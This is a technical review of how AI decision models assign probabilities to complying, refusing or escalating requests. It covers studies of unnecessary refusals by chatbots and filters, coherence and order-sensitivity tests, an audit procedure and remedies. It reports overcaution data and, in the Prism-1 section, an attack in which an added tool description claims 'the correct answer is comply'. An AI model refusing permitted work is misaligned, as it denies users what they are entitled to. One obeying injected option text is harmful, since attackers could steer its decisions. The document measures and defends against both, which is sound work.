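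The improvement carried over to new scenarios, where Jev interrupted 4 of 60 harmless actions, down from 15. But Clef Flash interrupted 7 of the same actions, up from 3. The actions were synthetic, and AI models wrote and labelled them. Beno also says that the study does not establish calibration. A count of false alarms at one threshold cannot show whether a model that states a probability of 0.9 is right nine times in ten, and a threshold of 0.5 minimises harm only if a missed hazard and an unnecessary interruption are equally bad.

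### Refusals by chatbots and by filters

Chatbots usually refuse without stating a probability, so researchers count how often they refuse prompts that they should answer. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) gave 19 models the same 141 prompts about protein design, arranged in groups of three. Each group set the same task for a harmless human protein, a protein from a dangerous pathogen, and a protein from an organism or toxin under the strictest controls. The models' overall refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%.

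A refusal rate alone does not show whether a model refuses the right prompts. Weidener and colleagues therefore also used Youden's J, the share of the riskiest prompts that a model refuses minus the share of harmless prompts it refuses. J is 0 for a model that refuses everything or nothing. Grok 4.20 had the highest J, at 0.79, but only the seventh-highest refusal rate. Claude Opus 4.7 had a J 65% lower than that of earlier versions and was no better at refusing the riskiest prompts, which suggests that it refused more harmless ones.

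J depends on how accurate the risk labels are. *RefusalBench* bases its risk levels on official classifications of organisms and toxins rather than on whether a particular answer would help someone cause harm, so some prompts in the riskiest group may deserve an answer. Half of the 18 leading models also sometimes gave partial help with warnings on these prompts, which a simple count of refusals would miss.

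The measured rate of unnecessary refusals can depend as much on the test as on the model. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) reports in an appendix how six current chatbots handled several public sets of harmless prompts that look dangerous. The chatbots refused between 0.4% and 2.8% of prompts in XSTest, an older set, but between 15.2% and 45.2% in FalseReject, a newer one. A developer who used only XSTest could conclude that unnecessary refusals had almost disappeared.

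Searching replies for phrases such as "I can't help" is a common shortcut for counting refusals, but it can overcount or undercount them. Over all the prompts Jordan used, it gave GPT-5 mini a refusal rate of 32.8%, while two AI judges that read the replies agreed that only 20.9% were refusals. The model often began with a refusal phrase and then answered. For Claude Opus 5, the phrase search gave 7.0% and the judges 11.5%, because its refusals tended to begin conversationally.

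Even a correct count can mix refusals from different parts of a system. A provider's filter may block the prompt before the model sees it, the model itself may decline, or another filter may stop the reply. Jordan logged filter blocks separately from the models' own refusals and found that, of the six chatbots, only Claude Opus 5 had a substantial share of prompts stopped by the provider's filter, before or during the reply. In *RefusalBench*, 99.8% of the clear refusals from Anthropic's models carried the same safety-policy code, which Weidener and colleagues attribute to Anthropic's service rather than to the models' own judgement of each case.

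If a filter causes half of an assistant's refusals, recalibrating the model's probability of "refuse" leaves that half unchanged. The software should record which part of the system refused each request, so that staff can work out how many of each part's refusals were warranted.

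## Robustness checks that need no correct answers

A well-calibrated model can still return probabilities that depend on which other options are listed. When Rajput and colleagues tested Jev, adding a label shifted the odds on individual texts but barely changed the expected calibration error. One reason is that calibration compares averages, in which opposite shifts cancel out.

Suppose a model chooses between complying and refusing. It gives "refuse" a probability of 0.63 on 100 requests, of which 63 warrant refusal, and 0.76 on another 100, of which 76 do. The developer then adds a third action, which is never right and which the model gives almost no probability. The log-odds of refusing rise by 0.3 nats on the first hundred requests and fall by 0.3 on the second, so the model now gives "refuse" a probability of about 0.70 on all 200. Of these, 139 (69.5%) warrant refusal, so the model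 is still well calibrated. But software that refuses requests automatically at a threshold of 0.7 used to refuse only the second hundred, and now refuses all 200.

A developer can find changes caused by the list of available actions by comparing the model's answers with each other instead of with an answer key. If two versions of a question must have the same right answer but the model's probabilities for them differ, at least one of those probabilities is wrong.

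### Ten questions about the same text

A model's probabilities are coherent if its answers to logically related questions follow the rules of probability. A model that gives 0.7 to "refusing is right" and 0.6 to "refusing is not right" is incoherent because the two should sum to 1, and software that relies on them could refuse or comply depending on which question the developer asked.

*Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) tested Jev's coherence on 160 texts. A hundred were pairs of sentences, and the model had to decide whether the first makes the second definitely true, definitely false or neither. The other 60 were medical research questions with passages that support a yes, support a no or leave the answer open. For each of the three labels, the researchers asked whether it applies, whether it does not apply, and whether one of the other two applies. They then asked the model, in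 a tenth question, to choose among all three. Every question repeated the labels' definitions and stated that exactly one label applies.

They asked Qwen3.8-27B the same questions through a prompt readout. The table shows the average size of each mismatch, where X, Y and Z are the three labels.

| Answers compared | Coherent result | Jev | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "X" and "not X" | Add up to 1 | 0.064 | 0.293 |
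| "X" and "Y or Z" | Add up to 1 | 0.054 | 0.343 |
| "X", "Y" and "Z" | Add up to 1 | 0.141 | 0.319 |
| "Y or Z" and the sum of "Y" and "Z" | Equal | 0.138 | 0.158 |
| "Not X" and "Y or Z" | Equal | 0.060 | 0.106 |
| "X" asked alone and X's probability on the list | Equal | 0.091 | 0.131 |

The researchers also checked whether the models gave "Y" a higher probability than "not X" or "Y or Z", both of which "Y" implies. Jev did so by more than 0.05 in 8% of these comparisons and Qwen in 15%.

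Noise explains little of Jev's mismatch on negation. Li and colleagues sent every question twice and calculated the mismatch that a perfectly coherent model would show with the same random variation. This noise floor was 0.013, about a fifth of the measured 0.064. The mismatch was largest when the probability of "X" was in the middle of the range, averaging 0.142 for probabilities between 0.3 and 0.7 and 0.018 for those at most 0.1 or at least 0.9.

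Qwen's result depends heavily on how the researchers obtained its probabilities. When they asked it to write down a probability instead of using the prompt readout, the mismatch on negation fell from 0.293 to 0.122. With the readout, Qwen rejected both a statement and its negation in 196 of 480 pairs, whereas with written probabilities it more often accepted both. A low score for a language model may therefore come partly from the readout. Qwen also answered without reasoning first, so these results do not show that decision models are more coherent than language models in general.

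Jev's three separate yes/no probabilities added up to 1.14 on average, and to more than 1 for 159 of the 160 texts. Exactly one of the three labels applies to each text, so the probabilities should average 1/3, but Jev's averaged 0.380. The researchers could measure this calibration error without knowing any correct label. A calibration test on the list answers would have missed it, because those probabilities always add up to 1.

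Dividing the yes/no probabilities by their total did not bring them closer to the list probabilities, on average. The average gap was 0.091 before and 0.096 after, so a threshold that works for one kind of probability may fail for the other.

According to Li and colleagues, TypeSafe's documentation states that separate questions need not satisfy such identities, because an answer chosen from a list is relative to the options listed, while a yes/no answer is absolute. It also advises against reusing a threshold from one form of question in another. This is a fair reply when several options can be right, for example when the company would accept either refusing or escalating. It is weaker against this study, because every question named the three labels and stated that only one applies.

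A harder objection is that some of the apparent incoherence may be sensitivity to wording. The study had no control for paraphrases, and an earlier audit of Jev found that negating a question changed the answers no more than rewording it did. In Li and colleagues' results, the two ways of expressing "not X" differed by 0.060, almost as much as the mismatch on negation. Developers have reason to worry about either cause, because their software usually sends only one wording.

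### Wording, negation and missing facts

*TypedBench* (Sharma, Duncan and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of wording. Its programs generate texts such as support tickets and work out each correct answer from a rule stated in the question. One rule sets a ticket's priority as its urgency, scored from 0 to 2, plus one point if the customer is angry and another if the customer has a gold or enterprise account. Jev's accuracy ranged from 71% to 95% across different wordings of this rule.

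Counting how often a model's answers change does not require knowing which answers are correct. Rewording the priority rule changed Jev's top answer on about 21% of tickets. Rewording the simpler question of whether an e-mail was a phishing attack changed 0.2% of answers. Deciding whether to refuse usually means applying a company's rule to several facts, so it may be more like the priority question.

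Negating the question gave mixed results. When Sharma and colleagues asked whether a customer was angry and then whether the customer was not, Jev's two probabilities added up to within about 0.02 of 1. The English version of Laya was off by 0.60 or more and answered largely as if the question had not changed. On phishing, Jev's accuracy fell from 99% to 76% when the question became "Is it safe to treat this message as genuine?" That question is not an exact negation, because a cautious reader could doubt that an e-mail is an attack and still think it unsafe to trust. For the same reason, "is it safe to comply?" is a poor substitute for "is refusing not right?"

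Other work finds similar problems with opposite questions. *Presentation Sensitivity in Typed Decision Models for Subjective Text Evaluation* reports that Cloudflare's Clef Flash picked the same text as both the more helpful and the less helpful in 68% of pairs. Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Syntactic Framing Fragility*, propose a measure of how consistently language models answer positive and negative wordings of the same ethical question.

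Sharma and colleagues also deleted the customer's account type, a fact that the priority rule needs. Two priority levels then fitted each ticket equally well, so a sound model would have split most of its probability between them. Jev still gave the level it rated most likely an average probability of 0.89. An office developer could delete the company's rule on client documents from the text in the same way. If that rule was the only reason to refuse and the probability of "refuse" stays at 0.90 without it, the original 0.90 did not depend on the rule.

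Underconfidence can cause unnecessary refusals too. Sharma and colleagues treated a missed phishing attack as 20 times as bad as a false alarm, so the policy that minimizes expected harm is to flag any e-mail with a probability of attack above 1/21, or 4.8%. Jev was underconfident and gave nearly all the legitimate e-mails a probability above that threshold. The rule flagged 498 of 500 e-mails, although almost half were legitimate. A developer could suspect a problem from the share of e-mails flagged, without knowing which ones were legitimate.

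### An audit for comply, refuse and escalate

The audit below combines these tests with the earlier ones on option lists. It is not a published standard, and nobody appears to have run all of it on a list of actions. In the table, "refusal log-odds" means the log-odds of refusing versus complying.

| Change | Held fixed | Quantity computed | Sound model | Sign of an overconfident refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
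| Repeat the call | Everything | Difference in refusal log-odds | Close to zero | Refuse passes the threshold in only some of the calls |
| Reorder the actions | Text, question, names and descriptions | Probability of refuse in each position | Same in every position | Refuse passes the threshold only in the position the software uses |
| Add an action that is never right, in last place | Text, question, original actions and their order | Change in refusal log-odds | No change beyond noise | The log-odds rise |
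| Add "decline", with the same description as "refuse", in last place | Text, question, original actions and their order | Refuse plus decline, minus the old probability of refuse | Zero | The sum rises |
| Remove escalate, then restore it | Text, question and other descriptions | Probabilities of comply and refuse | Neither falls on the shorter list, and both return to their old values | Comply falls, so refuse gains more than escalate had |
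| Ask whether refusing is the best action, then whether it is not | Text and definitions of all three actions | Sum of the two "yes" probabilities, and the gap between the first and the list's probability of refuse | Sum of 1 and no gap | The sum exceeds 1 and the first answer exceeds the list's |

The question should ask for the single best action, so that exactly one answer is right. The text should also say whether a reviewer is available, and this wording should be the same whether or not "escalate" is on the list.

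If the actions have codes such as A, B and C, the tester should vary the codes separately from the positions. For example, Clef Flash had almost no preference for a position but favoured label B by 8 percentage points on summaries and label A by 9 on jokes. To test longer lists, the tester can add several actions one at a time and keep "comply" as the fixed option for comparison, as Khan and colleagues did with their labels.

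Stable answers to repeated calls don't establish that a model is robust. When Perplexity's decision model compared the same two jokes again, it changed its choice in fewer than 0.1% of cases, but reversing a note about which joke earlier readers had preferred changed 40% of its choices. Repeated calls mainly measure how much noise to expect in the other steps. For a batch of requests, the squared-excess formula removes that noise from the average size of a shift.

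Passing every step does not show that the refusals are right. Li and colleagues point out that a model that always answered 1/3 for a label and 2/3 for its negation would pass all their checks, even though its answers would convey nothing about the text. Similarly, a gate that refused every request with probability 0.90 could pass most of this audit.

The audit is cheap to run on a decision model. If the tester uses all six orders of the three actions, sends every version twice and sends the original list once more at the end, each request takes 50 calls. Li and colleagues paid less than eight cents for 3,360 calls to Jev, so auditing 500 requests at that rate would cost about 57 cents.

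### A worked case

Suppose an employee asks the office assistant to send a client's contract to the client's outside lawyer. The software lists comply, refuse and escalate in that order, and refuses automatically if the probability of "refuse" is at least 0.7. All the numbers are invented. From the third row on, they are averages over every order of the original actions.

| Version | Comply | Refuse | Escalate | Added action | Refusal log-odds |
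|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order the software uses | 0.14 | 0.76 | 0.10 | none | 1.69 |
| Same call repeated | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.10 | none | 1.61 |
| Average over six orders | 0.21 | 0.66 | 0.13 | none | 1.15 |
| "Book a meeting room" added | 0.16 | 0.72 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 1.50 |
| "Decline" added | 0.16 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.29 | 1.53 (both refusals) |
| Escalate removed | 0.17 | 0.83 | not listed | none | 1.59 |
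| Escalate restored | 0.21 | 0.66 | 0.13 | none | 1.15 |

The refusal depends on where "refuse" appears in the list of actions. Its probability averages 0.58 when it is listed first, 0.76 when second and 0.64 when third. The assistant refuses automatically only when "refuse" is second, which is where the software happens to list it. A developer who only repeated the call would miss this and trust the refusal, because repetition changes the log-odds by only 0.08 nats.

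Adding "book a meeting room" to the list of actions raises the average probability of refusing from 0.66 to 0.72, which crosses the threshold. The new action gives no reason to refuse, and because it takes 0.01 of the probability, normalisation alone would have made refusing slightly less likely. The log-odds rise by more than 0.3 nats, well beyond the noise.

Adding "decline" to the list without changing the request raises the total probability of refusal from 0.66 to 0.74. Software that adds the probabilities of "refuse" and "decline" would refuse automatically, while software that checks only "refuse", at 0.45, would leave the request to a person.

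When escalate is removed from the list, the probability of refuse should be between 0.66 and 0.79, depending on how much of escalate's 0.13 shifts to it. Instead it rises to 0.83, because comply also falls from 0.21 to 0.17, even though losing the option to ask a person does not make complying a worse choice. Restoring escalate brings back the original probabilities, so a change in the model during the test is unlikely to explain the result.

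Finally, the model assigns a probability of 0.78 to "refusing is the best of the three actions" and 0.36 to "refusing is not the best of the three actions". These sum to 1.14 instead of 1. The second answer implies a probability of 0.64 for refusing, close to the average of 0.66 over the six orders.

With all three actions available, the probability of refusing in some form ranges across equally valid versions of the question from 0.58, when "refuse" is listed first, to 0.78. The threshold lies inside that range, so the software should send this request to a person instead of refusing it automatically.

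A single request can't show whether 0.76 is too high, but a batch can set a minimum for the error. Suppose the software gives refusal an average probability of 0.76 across 500 requests, and its answers to the negated question imply an average of 0.64. Both averages estimate the share of those requests that warrant refusal, so whatever that share is, at least one average is off by 6 percentage points or more.

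Staff can find out which by judging only a random sample of the refusals. If 130 of 200 are warranted, the share is 65%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 58% to 72%. The stated 0.76 lies above that interval, so these refusals are overconfident by about 11 points. If 152 of the 200 were warranted, 0.76 would be right, and the answer to the negated question would be suspect.

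## Remedies and what they cost

A developer who finds that an assistant's refusals depend on the option list can ask the question differently, average several answers, use a model with a different design, rescale the probabilities or pass doubtful requests on. These remedies address different faults, and some make another fault worse. The evidence again comes mostly from tasks that involve labelling or comparing texts, so applying it to the choice between complying, refusing and escalating is an inference.

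### One yes/no question per action

Yes/no scoring replaces "Which action is best?" with a separate question about each action. For the contract request, the three questions would be whether the assistant should comply, whether it should refuse and whether it should escalate. Because each question covers only one action, adding an action should leave the earlier answers unchanged.

Rajput and colleagues tried this with Jev on 1,000 texts, sending all the yes/no questions about a text in one call. Adding labels, up to a total of 128, changed the log ratio of the two original labels' "yes" probabilities by at most 0.02 nats (RMS). Adding one label to an ordinary list had changed the log-odds by 0.20 to 0.52 nats.

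Yes/no scoring, which picks the label with the highest "yes" probability, was correct 8.7 percentage points less often than Jev's choice from the list. Ties explain little of this gap, because yes/no scoring would still be almost seven points behind if every tie for first place counted as correct. With 128 labels, yes/no scoring was right 69% of the time, while Jev's choice from the list was right 85% of the time.

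Scores can be comparable across lists and still be poor at identifying the best option. Suppose the model's "yes" probability for escalating is always 0.15 too high, because asking a manager sounds reasonable for almost any request. The error is the same on every list, so the developer can still compare the score before and after a change to the list. But it biases the choice toward escalating over refusing on every request. Asking about each option separately also prevents the model from comparing close candidates, such as "card arrival" and "card delivery estimate", which both fit a message about a missing card. Rajput and colleagues did not test these explanations, but the explanations fit their recommendation to use the list to pick an answer and yes/no questions to get scores that remain comparable.

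### Averaging over orders

If the order of the actions affects the answer, the software can query the model several times with the actions in different orders and average the results. The *AnyJev Technical Report* does this for prompt readouts with "rotations", each of which moves the last option to the front and the others back one place. Three actions have three rotations, so each action appears once in every position.

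The report averages the logarithms of the probabilities and then normalises, so that the effect of position cancels. For example, if the first position adds 0.6 to an option's score, the second adds nothing and the third subtracts 0.3, then every action gains the same total of 0.3 over the three rotations, and the cancellation is exact. Averaging the probabilities would not guarantee this.

Averaging cancels the effect of position exactly only if position adds the same amount to every option's score. On two tasks with 20 options, reversing the list changed 33% of answers before averaging, and still changed 14% and 18% afterward. Averaging raised accuracy by 7.2 and 5.9 percentage points. For Laya, Khan and colleagues averaged up to ten random orders and gained at most 2.2 points, and none of the gains was clearly different from zero.

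Averaging over every rotation of a 20-option list takes 20 model runs instead of one. The *AnyJev* software can stop early once one option is far enough ahead. In two of four tests, this roughly halved the number of runs while keeping disagreement with the full average below 1%. In the other two, no stopping threshold met that standard.

With three actions, a developer can run all six orders and average the results, which removes the effect of order apart from noise between calls. In the worked audit, this lowered the probability of refusing from 0.76 to 0.66, below the threshold for automatic refusal. But averaging over orders does not remove the effect of which actions are on the list. Adding "book a meeting room" raised the average to 0.72.

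*AnyJev* also corrects for a model's general preference for some labels. It divides each probability by a power of the average probability that the same position received over past inputs, then renormalises. The idea is older than decision models. *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (2023) compares rotations with a similar correction, called PriDe, on exam questions. In *AnyJev*'s tests, the correction added 1.5 and 0.7 points of accuracy beyond the gains from rotations. For Laya, Khan and colleagues measured changes between −1.5 and +0.6 points, none clearly different from zero.

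This correction is risky for refusals because it assumes that no answer is far more common than the others. Suppose a model should comply with 90% of an office's requests and correctly gives comply an average probability of 0.90. For one doubtful request, it returns 0.60 for comply and 0.40 for refuse. With the power of 0.75 that *AnyJev* uses, the correction raises refuse to 0.78. Refusals really are rare in this office, but the correction treats their rarity as a bias and makes the model overconfident in refusing.

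### Shortlisting with Runoff

Huang and colleagues designed Runoff to remove order effects from long lists with less computation. It first asks the model a yes/no question about each option and keeps the highest-scoring ones, taking at least three and enough to make up 99% of the normalised yes/no scores. It then ranks these candidates by score, asks the model to choose among them in every rotation of that ranking, and averages the results. Runoff never uses the caller's original order, so that order cannot affect the answer.

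On two open language models and five sets of questions, shuffling the options changed 18.6% of answers when the model chose from a single list, 9.3% after averaging over rotations of the list, and none with Runoff. *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models* (2026), which compares such methods, also classes Runoff as order-invariant by construction. Hosted services can answer the same yes/no question differently when asked again, so some changes remained there even with Runoff. The rate fell from 5.3% to 0.9% for Jev and from 9.8% to 1.4% for Mercury Decide. For GPT-6 Luna, which repeats its answers exactly, it fell from 13.2% to zero.

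The yes/no scores alone were right 63.3% of the time, and adding the second step raised this to 69.0%. This gap supports the explanation that a model needs close candidates presented together to choose accurately between them. On questions with 20 options, Runoff scored 73.8%, compared with 74.5% for averaging over rotations and 73.0% for a single list. It did worse on reasoning questions, trailing rotation averaging by 1.5 and 3.1 points, because the shortlist more often left out the right answer.

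With a list of K options and a shortlist of m, the model reads K + m² options under Runoff and K² under the full set of rotations. For 20 tools and a shortlist of four, Runoff reduces the total from 400 to 36. When the only actions are comply, refuse and escalate, the shortlist contains all three, so Runoff increases the total from nine to 12. Runoff is therefore useful for agents with many tools, but not for the office assistant, which has a short list.

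Runoff also limits the influence of unsuitable additions. If "book a meeting room" is added to comply, refuse and escalate and gets a very low yes/no score, it normally misses the shortlist and leaves the odds among the other three unchanged. But if it is added to a list of only comply and refuse, it makes the shortlist because at least three candidates are required, and it could still shift the odds between the other two.

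### Models that ignore order

Instead of averaging, a system can sort the options so that the model receives the same list however the caller arranged it. *IJev* (2026) describes sorting them alphabetically by their text or by the scores the model gives when it rates each option separately.

A model that gives the same answer however its actions are ordered may still change its odds when the list itself changes. For example, if the software sorts the office actions alphabetically as comply, escalate, refuse, adding "book a meeting room" puts it at the top and moves the other three down. The model still gives the same answer for every arrangement of the four actions, but its odds of refusing rather than complying may differ from those on the three-action list.

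In *Prism-1*, Teng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested alphabetical lists of options on two language models trained to make decisions. Adding one irrelevant option moved 2% to 3% of answers from one original option to another. Sorting from Z to A instead of A to Z changed 7% to 9% of answers with no loss of accuracy, so alphabetical order had only made an arbitrary preference consistent. Models that give every option the same position but let the answer draw on all of them also failed to keep the odds between options constant.

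Teng and colleagues prove that a model meets both requirements for every question only if it scores each option separately and applies softmax to the scores. Their model, Prism-1, does this. It reads the request once, then reads each option in its own block, without access to the other blocks. An option's score is the log-odds of "yes" against "no" as the answer to whether that option is correct.

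The formula converts each separate "yes" probability to odds and normalises them, which gives the probability of each action if the judgments are independent and exactly one action is right. For example, "yes" probabilities of 0.20 for comply, 0.60 for refuse and 0.30 for escalate correspond to odds of 0.25, 1.5 and 0.43. Dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of 0.11, 0.69 and 0.20. Without escalate, the probabilities are 0.14 for comply and 0.86 for refuse, but the odds of refusing against complying are 6 to 1 on both lists.

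Separate scoring does not have to lower accuracy by nine points. After training on 9,100 examples, Prism-1 scored 79.5% with one base model and 78.0% with the other. Ordinary list readouts trained on the same examples scored 80.4% and 77.9%, and the differences were not statistically significant. Shuffling the list once changed about 7% of the ordinary readouts' answers and none of Prism-1's. Prism-1 was less accurate than the ordinary readouts on a set of questions for which it had no training data, so the loss of accuracy may be larger on unfamiliar tasks.

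The design also protects against manipulation. Someone who can add a tool to an agent's list could give that tool the description "the correct answer is comply". When Teng and colleagues tested options that named another option as correct, these redirected none of Prism-1's decisions, but between 3% and 55% of decisions in the other systems.

Prism-1 requires access to a model's weights, so customers of Jev or OpenAI cannot apply it to those services. Like Kev-4B, it has the weaknesses of Luce's rule. For example, removing escalate does not change the odds of refusing versus complying, even if the assistant should refuse nearly all the requests that needed a manager. A company that wants those requests refused would have to write that into the code or state it in the text, for example as "refuse if nobody is available to review the request".

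### Rescaling the probabilities

Temperature scaling addresses overconfidence. A tester collects requests with known right answers, finds the temperature at which the model's probabilities best fit those answers, and uses it from then on. In the *AnyJev* tests, a temperature fitted on 100 to 500 labelled examples of the same question reduced the calibration error from about 0.22 to 0.09 on one task and from 0.29 to 0.10 on the other.

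A temperature adjustment fitted on one question often fails on another. Khan and colleagues used support tickets to work out how Laya's temperature should change with the number of options, then applied the result to HR requests. On lists of 8 to 12 options, this raised the released model's calibration error by 9.2 percentage points. With 12 options, the best extra temperature was 4.0 for the tickets and 1.6 for the HR requests.

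A single temperature also cannot correct errors that differ between actions. In the earlier example of 1,000 requests, the model's stated probability was always 0.90, but 70% of its refusals and 95% of its compliances were right. If it chose only between those two actions, a temperature of about 2.6 would lower the stated probability to 0.70 for both, which is correct for refusals but 25 points too low for compliances. The developer needs a separate correction for refusals, fitted on labelled refusals. Even a separate correction cannot undo the effect of an added action that raises the odds of refusing for some requests and lowers them for others.

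### Sets instead of single answers

Conformal prediction returns a set of actions designed to include the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. In a common version, the tester takes labelled requests, records the probability the model gave the right action on each, and finds the threshold that about 90% of these probabilities meet or exceed. If the threshold is 0.15, the set for a new request contains every action with a probability of at least 0.15. The software can act when the set contains one action and ask a person otherwise. For the contract request, with 0.20 for comply, 0.60 for refuse and 0.20 for escalate, the set would contain all three actions.

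The method works even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated, but new requests must resemble the labelled ones. Khan and colleagues set the level on support tickets and tested the sets on HR requests with 12 options. For their fine-tuned Laya, sets meant to contain the right option 90% of the time did so only 84% of the time. The released model's sets contained it 99% of the time but averaged 5.9 options, too many to be useful.

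Setting the level again on 60 HR requests brought the rates to 87.5% and 92.1% on the other 213. With so few requests, both rates are compatible with 90%, so a small amount of new labelling may be enough. The guarantee is still only an average over all requests. If 90% of requests warrant compliance, the sets could reach 90% by containing the right action for all of those and for none of the requests that warrant refusal.

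### Passing doubtful cases on

Software can also accept answers whose probability is high enough and send the rest to a stronger model or a person. Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, tested this on tasks such as deciding which of two answers to a question is better. If Jev's highest probability fell below a threshold, GPT-6 Astra judged the case from scratch and its verdict replaced Jev's. The table shows the results at different thresholds.

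| Task | Threshold | Passed to GPT-6 | Accuracy, Jev and GPT-6 | Accuracy, GPT-6 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs of answers | 0.90 | 25% | 93.8% | 92.5% |
| Checking answers against evidence | 0.90 | 17% | 88.2% | 88.4% |
| Difficult pairs | 0.90 | 65% | 92.3% | 93.1% |
| Difficult pairs | 0.99 | 90% | 93.1% | 93.1% |
| Pairs in which the worse answer is more elaborate | 0.90 | 52% | 89.1% | 90.1% |
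| Pairs in which the worse answer is more elaborate | 0.99 | 76% | 90.1% | 90.1% |
| Best of four answers | 0.50 | 20% | 75% | 75% |
| Best of four answers | 0.90 | 71% | 74% | 75% |

The two models together can beat GPT-6 alone because they make different mistakes. But a threshold of 0.90 passed on between 17% and 71% of cases, depending on the task, so no single threshold suits every task.

The researchers chose these thresholds on the same cases they used to measure the results, which makes the results look better than they should. In a stricter test, they chose a threshold of 0.90 on 96 pairs and applied it to 1,610 others. The software sent 31.5% of those pairs to GPT-6, including 85% of the ones Jev got wrong. The combination was 93.4% accurate, compared with 90.9% for Jev alone and 92.5% for GPT-6 alone, and cost 41% as much as GPT-6. In a live test on 570 harder pairs, the combination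 matched GPT-6's accuracy of 90.2%, but it sent 74% of the pairs to GPT-6 and cost only a quarter less. If a member of staff took GPT-6's place, they would have to review 740 of every 1,000 requests at that rate.

To choose a threshold from about 100 labelled cases, Li and colleagues recommend allowing for bad luck in the sample. Each case scores +1 if the combination is right and the stronger judge alone is wrong, −1 if the reverse is true, and 0 otherwise. A threshold passes if

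average score − 1.645 × (standard deviation / √n) ≥ −0.02

where n is the number of cases. The software uses the passing threshold that sends on the fewest cases, or sends on everything if none passes. On one set of pairs, a threshold of 0.90 lost exactly two points on average, but the left side of the formula was −0.043, so the rule moved to 0.95. The rule treats all errors alike. A company that considers wrongful compliance ten times as bad as wrongful refusal would have to weight the scores accordingly.

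Changing the list of actions can also change whether a request is escalated. Suppose the model gives refuse a probability of 0.92 and comply 0.08, and the system escalates to a person when the higher probability is below 0.90. The developer then adds 14 unrelated tools. If actions behave like Jev's labels, the typical shift of 0.53 nats could go in either direction. A shift away from refuse would lower its probability to about 0.87 and send the request to a person, while a shift towards refuse would raise it to about 0.95 and the same request would be refused automatically.

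The order of the answers and the form of the question also affect the probabilities. When Li and colleagues rotated four candidate answers to the same prompt, Jev's highest probability varied by an average of 0.10. Averaging over the four orders separated right answers from wrong ones better but raised the calibration error from 0.046 to 0.106, so a threshold set for one order does not suit the average. Asking a two-way question as yes/no instead of as a list changed the probability by an average of 0.055.

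High thresholds catch most changes caused by order alone. Reversing the two answers changed Jev's choice in only 3 of the 1,293 pairs for which it first gave a probability of at least 0.90. High thresholds offer less protection against confident errors. When Jev judged long answers without any reference text, its probabilities separated right verdicts from wrong ones no better than chance, so no threshold would have helped.

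A low probability also does not show that a second answer will be better. In *ThinkJev*, Ding, Yang and Liu (2026) had one language model answer directly and, if that answer's probability fell below a threshold, reason in writing before answering again. Reasoning raised accuracy on multi-step decisions from 52% to 88%. But it often did not correct the decisions with the lowest initial probabilities, so the threshold saved little reasoning overall.

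Ding and colleagues also used a statistical test to choose a threshold that keeps the error rate among directly accepted answers below a target. With a target of 5%, their largest Qwen3.5 model answered 24.5% of decisions directly and was wrong on 3.9% of those. A smaller model could answer none directly. The guarantee depends on new decisions coming from the same source as the labelled ones, which is no longer true once the developer changes the list of actions.

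### Operating rules

The list of actions is safest when it does not change without notice. A developer should give it a version number that covers the names, descriptions and order of the actions, the wording of the question and the model version. That number should be stored with every logged probability, because probabilities from different versions are not directly comparable. Unrelated tools belong in a separate question, which Jev can answer in the same call without affecting the choice between complying and refusing.

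Developers should normally merge options that mean the same thing, such as "refuse" and "decline". But merging labels lowered accuracy in Li and Chen's test, so developers should compare the merged list with keeping both options and adding their probabilities in code.

The list also needs a fallback such as "escalate", which should be tested on both requests where it is right and requests where another action is right. In the earlier legal tests, Jev often failed to choose "none" when it was right and often chose it when it was wrong. A test with only one kind of request would miss one of these faults. The code should also have its own way to send a request to a person when the probabilities in a reply are low or missing.

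The developer has to set the thresholds again after any change to the list, the question or the way the software combines answers. This means rerunning a saved set of requests, relabelling those whose best action has changed, and checking refusals separately from compliances. If no threshold passes on the new list, the software should send every request to a person until one does.
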